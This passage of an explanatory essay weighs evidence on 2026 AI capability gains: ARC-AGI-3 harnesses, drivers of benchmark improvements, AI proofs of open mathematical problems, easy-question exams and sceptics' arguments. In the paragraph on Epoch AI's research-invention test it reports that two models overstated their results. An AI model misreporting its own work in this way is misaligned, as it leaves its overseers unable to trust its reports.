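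The foundation argued in March that such harnesses don't transfer to new games. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another. But the game with the large gain was not one of the three, so that harness did transfer to at least one new game. The result shows that transfer was unreliable for one model in early 2026.

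The comparisons below are the cleanest available for each cause.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Size: GPT-3 with 13 and 175 billion weights | Training text and number of tokens | Three-digit addition from under 10% to 80% |
| Reinforcement learning and long reasoning: GPT-4o and o3 | Pretraining loss, almost | ARC-AGI-1 from about 5% to 53% |
| Reasoning effort | Model and harness | About 14 points on the public ARC-AGI-3 games |
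| Model version: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Effort and harness | About 24 points on the same games |
| Memory between moves: GPT-5.6 Sol | Weights | From 13.3% to 38.3% on the same games |

None of the 2026 comparisons isolates the effect of size, because companies don't publish the number of weights in their leading models, and they usually change the data and reinforcement learning between versions. The table has no row for varied data because the best evidence comes from smaller models. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with tool use, for example, increasing the variety of the data helped more than increasing the quantity.

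Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has the same difficulty on a larger scale. On three of four measures of capability, reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Developers had begun to use more computation per answer, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning within the same few months, so the effects of these changes can't be separated using the trend alone. The fourth measure, WeirdML, shows no acceleration. On WeirdML, a model has only five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for conditions like these, but notes that it had only a year of earlier data to compare with. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement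 learning works best.

### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved problem is unfamiliar in one sense, because its answer can't be in the training data. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous unsolved problems. Besides the cycle double cover conjecture and VP ≠ VNP, Faisal mentions OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. Scores also rose on hard problems with known answers. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 29.2%.

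These proofs rule out the view that models only return answers close to ones in their training data. They are weaker evidence about how a model handles an unfamiliar kind of task. Models are trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, and a long new proof can consist of steps that each resemble known ones. Human proofs often do too, so this doesn't diminish the achievement. But a model that succeeds this way could still struggle in a field with little written material.

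Mathematics also suits current training methods. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicts that reasoning models will automate any domain where the base model has good knowledge of the subject and gets exact feedback on whether it is right. Mathematics meets both conditions, so the proofs fit the prediction. The foundation's own games are harder to explain this way. They require no subject knowledge, and the only feedback is whether a level ends, yet a general model almost reached the maximum score within six months of the paper.

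### Easy questions and original research

In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it focuses on known weaknesses. The best five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question.

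The drop needn't mean that the models lacked the relevant abilities. If mistakes were random and independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would be right five times in a row 86% of the time. But the mistakes were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of them. Longer reasoning can't restore a detail that the model never extracted from the picture, and it helped much less with these mistakes than with mistakes on text.

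In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could invent one.

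Training experiments give a numerical result, so the lack of a clear check can't explain the failure. But each check is slow and expensive, so a model can't run thousands of them as it can with proofs or short programs. The comparison is also demanding because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and many other researchers' ideas had presumably failed. The test covers only one task and two models, and a low score shows that these models fell well short of a good human result, but not that they can't do original research.

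### How the sceptics answer

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. It said the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It had already said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Epoch AI's result supports the view that models are weaker at creating new ideas, but the mathematical proofs count against it, at least for precisely stated problems.

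Models have now reached the target on two tests that the foundation designed to be hard for them, both times faster than most observers expected. A critic can fairly say that if each success only leads to a new test, no result could ever show that scaling works. The foundation replies that it wants to measure whatever gap remains, which requires a new test each time the gap narrows. Both can be right. New tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but the models' quick success on the earlier ones is a reason to be cautious about treating a low first score as a lasting limit.

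Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argued that leading models' reasoning still depended on what their training data covered. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation chose to measure efficiency by the number of actions taken in a new game, and by that measure Astra is now more efficient than most people. But it is far less cost-efficient. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

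It also needed far more training. Sutskever's teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, while a language model reads trillions of tokens before it plays a game. One reply is that the ten hours leave out most of the learning, because evolution and years of childhood experience had already prepared the teenager. Similarly, LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. But most of those raw signals repeat what came a moment before, and people blind from birth learn to speak and reason without them. Small models like Vakde's suggest that transformers can learn from little data when the problem is narrow enough, but nobody has yet trained a broadly capable one that way.

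LeCun uses the estimate to argue that text is the wrong source of training data. He thinks that an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what the system's own actions will change, and that it should learn this largely from video and other sensory data. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such systems. Astra's play partly answers his argument, because Astra inferred rules from a few actions, predicted the effects of its actions and planned ahead. But a grid with 16 colours and no randomness is much easier to predict than a real kitchen. The visual errors in *Humanity's First Exam* fit LeCun's view better, though they don't show that a new architecture is the only remedy.

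Marcus has long claimed that neural networks need explicit symbols. In 2025 he argued that models which call a code interpreter had vindicated him, because a program manipulates symbols by exact rules. The ARC-AGI-3 competition lends this some support, since Tufa Labs' system and Frieder's both write programs to play. Case and Danger also found that combining their symbolic program with the previous year's winning neural network raised the score to 31.53%. But Astra reached 99.9% in a harness with no code interpreter, using a notation it had invented. And in Rodionov's study, forcing a model to write its understanding as a program did not reliably help. Symbols seem useful for these tasks, but developers have not had to build them into the network by hand, as Marcus expected they would.

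These results do least to answer the objection about continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. In all the ARC-AGI-3 systems that Rodionov tested, the model began every game without files or notes from earlier games, and its weights never changed, so it kept nothing it had learned from one game to the next. Notes and compaction let a model learn within a task that lasts hours, and a developer could also save the notes and give them to the model later. Whether that can replace changing the weights probably depends on how much there is to learn. A page of notes can hold the rules of a game, but someone who has worked in a job for ten years would struggle to write down everything they now do differently.
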